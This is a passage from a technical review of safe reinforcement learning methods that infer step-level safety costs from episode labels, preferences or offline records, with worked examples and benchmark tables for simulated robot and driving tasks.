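The second column matters most to anyone who hopes to avoid labelling steps. The simulated reviewer labelled every step individually in half of the 14 tasks, namely the four Goal and Push tasks and the three driving tasks (a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking on a two-lane road). In Goal and Push, the robot touches small obstacles so briefly that a label on a long segment does little to identify which step was at fault. When Chirra and colleagues tried longer segments in Point Goal, the overestimate grew and performance fell sharply. In the driving tasks, an untrained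 policy was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been labelled unsafe, leaving almost no safe segments for comparison.

In the driving tasks, RLSF had about as few violations as PPO-Lagrangian with true costs, so a cost model can learn driving safety from step labels, though this doesn't show that episode labels are enough.

The learned costs can at least be reused. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with Point, the easiest of the simulated robots to control, using only readings about its surroundings. They then used the model to train a four-legged robot on the same task without any new labels. In the Circle task, the four-legged robot earned a reward of 2.00 with 0.18% violations, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% when it trained on true costs. In the Goal task, it earned 1.20, compared with 1.45 with true costs, and stayed within the budget.

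### TraCeS and violations that cannot be undone

RLSF must be given the budget, but a reviewer who judges whole drives may sense when the driving has gone too far without having a number in mind. TraCeS, a method by Low and colleagues, learns from such judgments without being given the cost function or the budget.

It assumes that violations are *monotone*, meaning that once an episode becomes unacceptable, nothing later can make it acceptable again. Low and colleagues give the examples of crashing, entering a forbidden region and exceeding a total safety budget. The assumption would not suit a reviewer who forgives a bad moment if the system recovers well. For example, a doctor might accept a record with a short fall in blood pressure that the next dose corrected, but reject the same record if it stopped before the correction.

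If violations are monotone, the chance that an episode is still acceptable can only stay the same or fall with each step. TraCeS therefore gives each step a factor f between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

P(no violation so far) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_t

A factor of 1 means that the step did not lower the chance, and a factor near 0 means that the step probably caused a violation. The inferred cost of the step is −log f, using the natural logarithm. Suppose that a car follows the lane, moves slightly towards a cyclist, passes too close and then clips the handlebar:

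| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor f | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.057 (product) |
| Inferred cost −log f | 0 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 2.30 | 2.86 (sum) |

The cost model gives the episode a 5.7% chance of being acceptable, and the last step carries 80% of the inferred cost.

The factors come from a small recurrent network that reads the steps in order and keeps a running summary, so the same action can have different inferred costs at different times. In the experiments, an episode becomes unacceptable when its total true cost passes 25. Earlier unsafe steps may get a factor close to 1, because they also appear in acceptable episodes, while the step that takes the total past 25 gets a low one. Inferred costs tended to peak around that step. This is useful for training, but it makes the inferred costs a poor guide to which actions are dangerous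 in themselves, and Low and colleagues warn against reading them as the hidden true costs.

TraCeS trains on the original likelihood that RLSF had to abandon. It keeps training stable by having the network output a logarithm for each step, no lower than −7, and adding these logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers. Labels at checkpoints also help, because the model can learn from short opening stretches as well as full episodes.

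### Turning an acceptance rate into a budget

The user of TraCeS chooses what share of episodes must be acceptable. Low and colleagues use 90%, so the average of P over the policy's episodes must be at least 0.9. Constrained methods can't use this condition directly, because they need a cost that adds up over the steps of an episode.

Taking logarithms turns each episode's product into a sum. However, the condition concerns the average of P over many episodes, and the logarithm of an average is not the same as the average of the logarithms. *Jensen's inequality* says that the logarithm of an average is always at least as large. It is therefore enough to require that

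average of (total inferred cost per episode) ≤ −log 0.9 = 0.105

This is the standard constrained problem, with 0.105 as the budget. The cyclist episode, at 2.86, uses 27 times that amount.

The new condition is stricter than the original one. Suppose that 95 out of 100 episodes have a P of 1 and five are like the cyclist episode. The average P is 0.953, which meets the 90% target, but the average inferred cost is 5 × 2.86 ÷ 100 = 0.143, which exceeds the budget. The budget allows at most three such episodes in 100. It allows fewer when the cost model assigns a higher probability that each bad episode was unacceptable. If each had a cost of 7, the budget would allow only one in 100.

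This margin protects against chance error in averaging, but not against a wrong cost model. If the model gives a dangerous manoeuvre a factor of 0.99, the policy can use it freely. Low and colleagues also discount later costs in continuing tasks, as many implementations do. The discounted total is smaller than the undiscounted total, so meeting the budget no longer guarantees the acceptance rate.

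### Dangers that depend on history

The running summary and the Jensen step both come from an earlier method. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, studied rules that depend on more than the present state and action. In one task, a simulated car could spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. Whether a car outside the zone is breaking this rule depends on where it was before. In another task, a walking robot's average speed over the last 50 steps had to stay below a limit.

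Low and Kumar's safety model also adds up a log-probability for each step, and the policy receives the running summary as well as the current state. Unlike TraCeS, their method collects no labels during training. They first let an unconstrained learner produce about 400,000 episodes per task, and a script labelled each one safe or unsafe. The trained model classified episodes with 97–99% accuracy. Human reviewers could not realistically label that many episodes, and TraCeS cut the number to thousands by collecting labels for the current policy's episodes instead.

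Low and Kumar tested the main parts of the design on seven robot tasks, with a target of 90% safe episodes. The full method learned safe policies that still achieved good reward. A version whose policy did not receive the running summary did worse in three tasks, though it remained fairly safe in most. A version that adjusted the Lagrange multiplier using the original condition, without the Jensen step, missed the 90% target in every task. The stricter condition therefore seems to matter in practice.

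### How TraCeS compares

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden budget of 25, running each one eight times. On average, TraCeS stayed within the budget in all 12. They could run RLSF on eight of the tasks. In the table, each cell gives the reward and then the true cost:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true costs | RLSF, budget known | TraCeS, neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
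| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

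TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF in six of the eight tasks. RLSF used less than 3 units of the 25-unit cost budget in four tasks, which fits its tendency to overestimate costs.

In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, however, TraCeS earned less reward than RLSF and had a higher true cost. In Walker2d, its policy earned 21% less reward and had a true cost of 24.1, compared with 0.3 for RLSF. In Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, TraCeS also earned 13% to 21% less reward than PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs, and had a higher cost. But even when trained on the true costs, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the budget in three of the eight tasks, so some violations come from the constrained training method and not from the labels.

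The comparison is not entirely fair to RLSF. Low and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, which stayed "acceptable" until the running total passed the budget, so a segment labelled "acceptable" can contain many unsafe steps. RLSF assumes that a safe segment contains none, so its guarantee of caution no longer applies. This may help explain why RLSF exceeded the budget in CarCircle1, where its results also varied widely between runs.

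The remaining four tasks reward different robots for running along a corridor:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, true costs | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 683.7 / 25.4 | 590.5 / 21.4 |
| BallRun | 579.5 / 17.8 | 457.0 / 24.7 |
| CarRun | 577.7 / 22.0 | 568.3 / 23.3 |
| DroneRun | 459.0 / 33.2 | 440.0 / 13.6 |

Low and colleagues also built a simpler method that learns a cost for each step and a budget at the same time, without a running summary. The learned budget is ambiguous, because adding the same amount to it and to every episode's total cost changes none of the method's predictions. The method stayed within the true budget in only five of the 12 tasks, but in four of those five it earned slightly to moderately more reward than TraCeS. TraCeS is more reliable across tasks, with some loss of reward.

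These results don't directly test the 90% target. Low and colleagues trained policies to reach a target share of acceptable episodes, but they report the average true cost. A policy can average less than 25 and still exceed 25 in many episodes, and the Walker2d average of 24.1 is only 0.9 below that threshold.

The main results also rely on more than one label per episode. In the 1,000-step tasks, the simulated reviewer gave a label every 20 steps, or 50 per episode. Low and colleagues separately tested a single label at the end of each episode in four tasks. TraCeS stayed within the cost budget in Ant (16.6) and CarRun (6.2), slightly exceeded it in AntRun (26.6), and reached twice the budget in HalfCheetah (50.8). A single label can therefore be enough for some tasks, but the experiments don't show how to predict which ones.

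Low and colleagues also trained the cost model on existing labelled records before training the policy. When they skipped this step in four tasks, all four policies still stayed within the budget, but most earned less reward. The cost model lengthened training by only about 4% in the two tasks they timed.

### Learning from comparisons

Reviewers may find it easier to say which of two episodes was safer than to judge either one alone. PbCRL, the method introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026), combines these comparisons with a safe or unsafe label for each episode.

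The usual way to learn from comparisons is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which converts a difference in cost into a probability. If two episodes have total inferred costs C₁ and C₂, then

P(episode 1 is judged safer) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

Equal costs give a probability of 0.5, and an advantage of 2 gives 0.88. PbCRL treats a safe or unsafe label as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose inferred cost is set to 0. Safe episodes should then have negative total costs and unsafe ones positive total costs, and the policy must keep its average total cost at or below 0.

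A cost model can get every one of these judgments right and still produce an unsafe policy. Suppose that four episodes have true costs of 10, 15, 18 and 61, and the budget is 20:

| | Episode A | Episode B | Episode C | Episode D | Average | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost, budget 20 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 61 | 26 | no |
| Inferred cost, limit 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.2 | −0.125 | yes |
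| Inferred cost with D raised by 1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 0.125 | no |

The first set of inferred costs ranks the episodes correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit. But it greatly understates how bad episode D was, so the average looks acceptable. Li and colleagues argue that such extreme episodes are typical of safety problems, because one violation often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle may stay tangled with it for many steps.

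PbCRL counters this with a margin δ, called a *dead zone*. During training, the loss on an unsafe episode becomes small only once the model gives it a cost well above δ, not just above 0. This pushes the costs of unsafe episodes upwards, as in the last row of the table. Li and colleagues prove that the margin gives unsafe episodes higher inferred costs than the ordinary loss would. They do not prove that these costs are the right size, which can't be checked against the labels because the labels contain no amounts. A margin of 1 worked best in their tests, while a margin of 2 made the policy too cautious. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share in the latest labels, but that share doesn't measure how bad the unsafe episodes were.

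Another term in the loss pushes the cost model's estimates apart, because a policy learns slowly if all episodes have similar estimated costs. Without this term, the final reward in the Goal task was 20.7 instead of 23.4. With the term at ten times its chosen weight, training became unstable and the reward fell to 6.5.

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF, with a plain Bradley–Terry model, and with PPO-Lagrangian using true costs. Each cell again gives reward and then true cost:

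| Task (budget) | True costs | PbCRL | RLSF | Plain Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,084 / 3.3 | 2,494 / 5.6 |
| Walker2d (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,415 / 3.7 | 2,807 / 4.9 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 | 5,948 / 5.9 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
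| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

PbCRL stayed within the budget in all six tasks, while the plain model exceeded it in five. In Walker2d, the plain model stayed within the budget and earned more reward than PbCRL, so the dead zone can also reduce reward when it isn't needed to meet the budget.

In the Button task, the plain model's policy exceeded the budget by 27%, even though the model classified 82% of episodes correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL. A developer who checked only how often each cost model agreed with reviewers would have wrongly chosen the plain model.

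RLSF did badly in the Goal, Push and Button tasks, where it learned from labels on whole episodes. In Goal, its policy had a true cost of 8.2, but the cost model estimated 89.5, more than four times the budget. The policy lost most of its reward because it was trained to reduce this overestimated cost. When Chirra and colleagues used step labels in their own Point Goal task, RLSF came within 6% of the reward earned with true costs. The budgets and label counts differed, but the results suggest that RLSF depends heavily on fine-grained labels wherever contact with an obstacle is brief.

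PbCRL also did well in two driving tasks, a blocked road and a lane change, where its average costs were 0.07 and 0.08 against a budget of 0.1. The plain Bradley–Terry model exceeded the budget in both tasks, and RLSF earned less reward than PbCRL. There is no direct comparison between PbCRL and TraCeS.

PbCRL collects most of its labels before policy training begins. Of its 20,000 queries, 18,000 are about recorded episodes and 2,000 are about episodes from the new policy. Without those 2,000 queries, the true cost was 22.7 in Goal and 37.5 in Push, both over each task's limit. With them, it fell to 18.5 and 34.9, both within the limit.

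For the 18,000 earlier queries, Li and colleagues used episodes recorded from a PPO-Lagrangian learner that had trained on the true costs, so the records already covered the behaviour of a system learning to respect the limit. A real project would lack this advantage, because a developer without a cost function could not produce such records and would have to start from whatever episodes existed.

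## How are step costs inferred from a fixed set of records?

Some developers have only an archive, such as last year's drives or the records of discharged patients. They cannot run new episodes, and the people who labelled the old ones may no longer be available. RLSF, TraCeS and PbCRL all use labels on episodes from the new policy, so none of them can be used here without changes.

Without new episodes, a danger that the cost model has underestimated goes undetected. Training even steers the policy towards dangerous manoeuvres that earn reward, because their inferred cost is low. As in other offline methods, keeping the new policy close to the recorded behaviour limits the damage.

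### Dividing one stop label among the steps

Gelo and colleagues start from an archive in which each episode is labelled by whether a supervisor halted it. A halted episode has a total cost of 1, and its record ends at the halt. Any other episode has a total cost of 0. A critic learns poorly from a single 1 after a long row of zeros, so Redistribution-based Cost Inference (RCI) spreads that 1 over the earlier steps that made the halt more likely.

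The technique behind it, *return decomposition*, comes from research on delayed rewards. A model learns to predict an episode's total, and each step receives the amount by which it changed the prediction. Gelo and colleagues use a recurrent network that reads an episode step by step. They train it to match the total cost of each recorded episode, then run it on every *prefix* of the episode, meaning the first step, the first two steps, and so on:

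inferred cost of step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

The prediction before the first step counts as 0. The last step also receives a correction equal to the true total minus the final prediction.

Suppose that a car keeps its lane, speeds up, turns into a narrow gap and then comes too close to another vehicle, where the supervisor halts it:

| Step | Predicted total | Change | Correction | Inferred cost | Original cost |
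|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 0.05 | 0.05 | none | 0.05 | 0 |
| Speeds up | 0.10 | 0.05 | none | 0.05 | 0 |
| Turns into the gap | 0.40 | 0.30 | none | 0.30 | 0 |
| Comes too close | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1 |

The inferred costs sum to 1, like the original ones. Turning into the gap now has its own cost, so the critic no longer has to learn the danger of that turn entirely from the next step.

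Inferred costs can also be negative. If another driver backs out of the gap in time, the predictions might be 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.04. The costs are then 0.05, 0.25, −0.20 and −0.10. They sum to 0, the right total for a safe episode, because the negative costs of the steps that removed the danger cancel the positive costs of the earlier steps.

### What the theorem guarantees

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged. Every episode keeps its original total cost, so every policy keeps its expected total cost. The same policies are therefore within budget, and the same one among them earns the most reward.

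However, the proof adds up costs without a discount, while their definition of the constrained problem includes one. With a discount of 0.9, the original cost in the example counts for 0.9³ = 0.729, because the violation is on the fourth step. The inferred costs count for

0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.30 + 0.729 × 0.60 = 0.775

A policy that always produced this episode would meet a budget of 0.75 under the original costs and exceed it under the inferred ones. The discrepancy depends on how far the costs move. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost 20 steps earlier increases its weight by 22%. Since redistribution mostly moves costs to earlier steps, the error will usually make the policy more cautious. A developer can avoid this error by not discounting safety costs.

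The theorem also holds however inaccurate the predictions are, because the correction always makes the step costs add up to the total. If a network predicts 0 for every prefix, the correction puts the whole cost back on the last step.

A network can predict every final total correctly and still produce useless step costs. Unsafe records stop at the halt, so they tend to be shorter than safe ones. A network could learn to predict 1 until a drive reaches its full length, and 0 at that point. An unsafe drive would then have costs of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a safe one would have 1, 0, 0 and −1, so only the first step would be marked as dangerous in either drive. In the three highway drives that Gelo and colleagues plot, the higher costs fall on actions that led up to the violation, so their network learned something better than this. But we cannot conclude from the theorem that redistribution helps,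 so the case for it depends on experiments.

### The highway and robot-arm tests

Gelo and colleagues recorded 5,000 simulated episodes each of the highway task and the robot arm task with a spherical hazard region. The policies that produced the recordings had trained on task reward alone, so the cars collided often and the arm ignored the hazard. For the main highway test, half of the data came from a policy trained this way and half from random actions. A program supplied all the stop labels.

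They then trained policies with batch-constrained Q-learning and a Lagrange multiplier, changing only the costs:

| Method | Cost of each step |
|---|---|
| Reward only | none, with an unlimited budget |
| Sparse | 1 at the halt, 0 elsewhere |
| Hazard | a classifier's estimate that the step belongs to an unsafe episode, plus its estimate that the step is the halt |
| RCI | the redistributed cost |

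RCI had the lowest violation rate in both tasks. Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction but don't specify which alternative they are comparing it with. On the highway, RCI's reward did not differ significantly from the reward-only policy's (p = 0.35), but with about five runs of each method, the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of reward.

The critics' predictions may explain why RCI did better. The hazard critic's predicted cost rose just before the violation, only slightly earlier than the sparse critic's. With RCI, the predicted cost rose gradually as the car approached traffic. RCI also reduced violations when the records came only from the reward-trained policy or only from random actions.

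The way policies were selected weakens the result. For each method, three policies were trained at each of five budgets, and the paper reports the one of these 15 with the fewest violations, tested on 1,000 new episodes. It does not explain how violations were counted for this selection. If all 15 policies were run in the simulator, a hospital could not copy the procedure, because it would have to try unsafe policies on patients to find the safest one. It is also unclear how the budgets differed. They were set at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the episodes' total costs, but if every total is 0 or 1, each of those percentiles must also be 0 or 1.

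Gelo and colleagues name two limits besides the need for good coverage. RCI handles only one yes-or-no safety rule at a time, and the costs it infers are statistical, not causal. Suppose drivers in the records usually brake hard just before a collision. If the network detects the danger only when the braking starts, it assigns the cost to the braking, and the policy may learn not to brake.

They conclude that stop labels contain enough information for safe offline learning and that richer labels are unnecessary. Their two tasks support this only for simple rules. In each task, a single distance determines whether a step is unsafe, and the recorded state includes the positions needed to calculate it. A rule about acceptable lane departures would be much harder to learn from stop labels.

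### Learning from undesirable episodes

Some archives identify the worst episodes but don't mark where each one went wrong. A car company, for example, may keep its accident recordings. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from 50 undesirable episodes, which earned high reward but violated the safety limit, and 200 unlabelled ones. The unlabelled set mixes similar bad episodes with safe ones that also earned high reward. The records include neither rewards nor safety costs.

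The method uses *multiple instance learning*, in which a label applies to a whole bag of items. In SafeMIL, the items are episodes, or short pieces of them. Some bags contain only undesirable episodes, and others contain a random draw from the unlabelled set. If a fraction α of the unlabelled episodes are good, the chance that a bag of K contains at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^K

If 10% of episodes are good, the chance that a bag contains at least one good episode is 10% for a bag of one, 57% for a bag of eight and almost 100% for a bag of 128, the size that Burnwal and colleagues used.

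A neural network gives every recorded step a cost between 0 and 1. A bag's score is the average total cost of its episodes. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model to make undesirable bags score higher than unlabelled ones, so the network learns to give high costs to steps that are more typical of the undesirable set.

Burnwal and colleagues prove that the undesirable bag has the higher score with the probability given by the formula, but they assume that all undesirable episodes have similar costs. Ordinary variation in those costs could easily outweigh the effect of one good episode in a bag of 128, which lowers the average by less than 1%. In practice, the comparison is reliable only if a substantial share of the unlabelled episodes are good.

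The policy then learns by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled episodes, each with a weight of

weight = e^(−inferred total cost ÷ 0.5)

An episode with an inferred total cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a total cost of 3. SafeMIL therefore uses its step costs only to decide which records to copy, and it has no cost critic or budget.

The tests covered six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, a robot had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and in the other three it had to navigate around boundaries or hazards. The table gives the average true cost per episode above that of a reference policy, which had trained on the true rewards and costs. A negative number means that a policy was safer than the reference:

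| Task | Plain behaviour cloning | Best of four alternatives, including cloning | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point Circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point Goal | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Point Button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method in four tasks, and it kept 87% to 99% of the reference policy's reward in the three speed-limit tasks. In Point Circle, its excess cost was eight times that of the best alternative, a method that learns from comparisons.

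Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best alternative. This figure is fragile because it is a median of ratios between excess costs. In Ant, the ratio is nearly 30, mainly because SafeMIL came very close to the reference. In Point Button, both excess costs are negative, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

The data also made the task easier than usual. The bad episodes came from the most costly quarter of a larger collection and the good ones from the least costly quarter. In Walker2d, the average cost was 325 for the bad episodes and 12 for the good ones. Real driving includes many episodes of intermediate cost.

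### Records with every level of risk

*OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) drops this division into good and bad. Its larger dataset contains high-reward episodes with any level of safety cost, and a separate small set contains undesirable episodes. As before, the records contain no rewards or costs.

OSIL trains its cost model on short stretches of episodes, using two objectives together. The first uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare an undesirable stretch with one from the larger dataset, and trains the cost model to give the undesirable stretch a higher total cost. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the larger dataset also includes dangerous episodes, but they are right on average. The second objective makes the internal representations of steps from the same stretch similar, so that the model gives neighbouring steps similar costs. Removing the second objective made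 the policies less safe overall.

Unlike SafeMIL, OSIL then trains a cost critic on the inferred costs, so the policy can avoid an action that leads to trouble later. The policy minimises

cloning error + α × predicted future cost

where the cloning error measures how unlikely the policy is to take the recorded actions. The weight α rises when the policy's actions have higher predicted costs than the recorded ones, and falls when they are safer.

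The cloning term takes the place of the missing reward. If the recorded episodes earned high reward, a policy that behaves similarly should also earn high reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove a lower bound:

new policy's reward ≥ recorded policy's reward − (2ε ÷ (1 − γ)) × √D

Here ε is the largest gain or loss in reward that a single action can cause, γ is the discount, and D measures the largest difference between the two policies in any state. The bound is loose, since even with a discount of 0.99 and a D of 0.01 it allows the reward to fall by 20ε. Training also reduces the average difference between the policies instead of the largest one, so the bound does not cover rarely visited states well.

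In the same six tasks, OSIL's policies were nearly 2.8 times safer than the best alternative's, measured by excess cost averaged across the tasks. Burnwal and colleagues describe OSIL's safety as comparable to that of a method trained on the true rewards and costs. When they reduced the undesirable set in Point Circle from 50 episodes to five, OSIL's safety gradually declined but remained better than the alternatives'. They did not compare OSIL with SafeMIL.

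Neither method lets a developer set a budget in real units, because both cost models learn only from comparisons. OSIL's formulas begin with a budget, but its final training objective replaces the budget with the weight α, whose scale the developer must choose. Without new episodes, the developer cannot check whether that scale gives an acceptable violation rate.

OSIL also depends on what the undesirable set includes. If it has examples of cars running red lights but none of tailgating, the cost model is unlikely to learn to penalise tailgating. If many of the recorded episodes earned low reward, the cloning term trains the policy to do the task badly. Burnwal and colleagues name this as a key limitation.

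### Training on segment labels without a cost model

Errors in an inferred cost can accumulate when a critic sums it over hundreds of steps. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) avoid this in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* by training the policy directly on the labels. Their method, PReSa, uses pairs of recorded segments, with a judgment of which segment does the task better and a safe or unsafe label for each. The judgment concerns only reward, so the preferred segment may be unsafe.

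PReSa first trains a reference policy by behaviour cloning on all the segments. It then scores a segment by how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions than the reference policy is:

score = sum over steps of β × log(new policy's probability of the action ÷ reference policy's probability)

where β is a fixed weight. The method subtracts the average score of all segments and converts the result into a probability that the segment is safe, using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model. The constraint requires the average probability of the correct safety label to be at least δ. Within that constraint, PReSa makes the actions in preferred segments more likely, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims.

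A small change in the policy can be enough to meet the constraint. Suppose β is 1, δ is 0.95 and the average score is 0. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the reference policy to take each action in a safe 64-step segment, the score is 64 × log 1.05 = 3.1, which converts to a probability of 0.96, just above δ. For an unsafe segment, the policy has to become less likely to take the recorded actions, including the harmless ones, because the label doesn't indicate which step was at fault.

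The constraint measures how well the policy's action probabilities separate safe from unsafe recordings. Unlike a budget, it does not include the expected safety cost of running the policy. Gong and colleagues prove that the measure will be similar on new segments if there are enough labels, and conclude that a policy that satisfies the constraint on the records will very probably stay safe in use. However, the proof only covers new segments drawn from the same source as the records, and the new policy will encounter different situations, which is the usual problem of distribution shift.

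Gong and colleagues tested PReSa on 38 simulated tasks with 10,000 segment pairs per task. A program produced the labels from the true rewards and costs. The table compares it with a two-stage method, which learns reward and cost models from feedback before training a policy, and with the same kind of policy trained on true rewards and costs. Each cell gives the average reward on a normalised scale, then the average cost as a multiple of the limit, and then the number of tasks within the limit:

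| Tasks | PReSa | Two-stage method | True rewards and costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in SafetyGym | 0.25 / 1.23 / 15 | 0.32 / 1.70 / 8 | 0.54 / 1.06 / 9 |
| 8 in BulletGym | 0.41 / 0.81 / 7 | 0.59 / 1.49 / 2 | 0.68 / 1.04 / 5 |
| 9 in MetaDrive | 0.32 / 0.51 / 9 | 0.37 / 1.25 / 2 | 0.42 / 0.80 / 7 |

PReSa met the limit in 31 of the 38 tasks, more than either of the others, but it earned the least reward in all three groups. Copying the episodes that were safe under the true costs also met the limit in 31 tasks. PReSa's average cost in SafetyGym was above the limit, mainly because of large violations in a few tasks, such as a cost of 5.89 times the limit in Hopper. The paper's main text gives a SafetyGym average of 0.78, but for only ten selected tasks.

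The reward comparisons helped even when the preferred segment was unsafe. When Gong and colleagues removed all such pairs, the average reward in BulletGym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the average cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. A developer who discards unsafe recordings before collecting preferences may therefore get a less safe policy.

A small test with real human labels also used two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. People judged the drives without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 85% of PReSa's drives as safe, compared with 63% for the two-stage method and 77% for a third method, which learned from a single overall preference between segments. Each method had only 30 drives per task, so the gap between 85% and 77% is about five drives and could be due to chance.

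### Learning from safe episodes alone

An archive may contain only careful behaviour, with no unsafe episodes to label. The learner then has to infer the safety rule from what the experts avoided, which is called *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. The usual approach assumes that the rewards are known and looks for cases where an expert gave up some reward. If drivers in a traffic jam never use the empty hard shoulder, although it would save them time, there is probably a rule against it. The fact that they never visit a nearby car park is not evidence of a rule, because they had no reason to go there.

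Most methods of this kind do not work from fixed records alone. According to *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), they often explore during training, which can be costly or unsafe, and even one method built on two fixed datasets still explores.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) introduces SafeQIL, which has the same drawback because it runs new episodes throughout training. It also learns from 40 safe demonstrations per task, which people recorded by steering simulated robots with a keyboard. Neither the demonstrations nor the new episodes need safety labels.

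SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. In familiar states, the policy mostly receives the task reward r. In unfamiliar ones, it mostly receives a penalty:

effective reward = φ × r + (1 − φ) × log φ

With a task reward of 1, a state with a φ of 0.9 is worth about 0.89, and one with a φ of 0.1 is worth about −1.97. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of an unfamiliar state at that of a matching demonstration state. This discourages the policy from leaving the demonstrated area for a large but uncertain reward, while still rewarding it for returning.

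Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with SAC, an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety, and with the people who gave the demonstrations. Each cell gives reward and then true cost:

| Task | SAC | SafeQIL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
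| Car Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30% to 92% lower than SAC's, but its average cost exceeded the common budget of 25 in all four tasks. In three of them, the human demonstrators committed no violations and earned more reward than SafeQIL.

The classifier measures familiarity, which is only a rough substitute for safety. It penalises harmless states that no demonstrator visited. It also scores only states, so it does not immediately penalise a dangerous action in a familiar state, such as accelerating towards a junction where the demonstrators always braked. The penalty comes only once the car reaches a state that the demonstrators avoided.

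## Can a learner do without step costs by copying only safe episodes?

Inferred step costs can be wrong in ways that the labels do not reveal. A developer with labelled episodes can instead use a simpler method that needs no step costs or cost critic. The developer keeps only the episodes that a reviewer judged safe and trains a policy on them by behaviour cloning.

### Cloning the safe episodes

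Copying only safe episodes is a strong baseline. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025) tested it on 38 simulated tasks in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*. Policies trained to copy all the records met the safety limit in only seven tasks, while those trained to copy just the safe episodes met it in 31 but earned less reward. In the MetaDrive driving tasks, average reward fell from 0.42 to 0.18 on a normalised scale.

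Part of that loss comes from discarding whole episodes. A two-minute drive with one bad lane change may also contain the best merge in the archive, and filtering out the drive removes both. Cloning also cannot improve on the recorded driving, because a cloned policy only imitates the mixture of drivers in its data. A learner with critics can in principle combine a quick merge from one drive with a careful exit from another.

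The safe episodes also include lucky ones. If a driver speeds past a blind junction when nobody is coming, the episode is labelled safe, and the policy learns to speed past blind junctions. The safe label also hides how close an episode came to exceeding the cost budget. If the budget is 25, an episode with a cost of 24 counts the same as one with a cost of 0, so a policy that copies both with small errors may go over the budget.

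### Learning from the rejected episodes too

Gong and colleagues' own method, TraC (unrelated to TraCeS), also uses the discarded records. It sorts episodes into a desirable and an undesirable set. The desirable set contains the safe episodes with the highest rewards (the top half in most tasks and the top quarter in the driving tasks). The undesirable set contains every unsafe episode and, for some tasks, the safe episodes with the lowest rewards.

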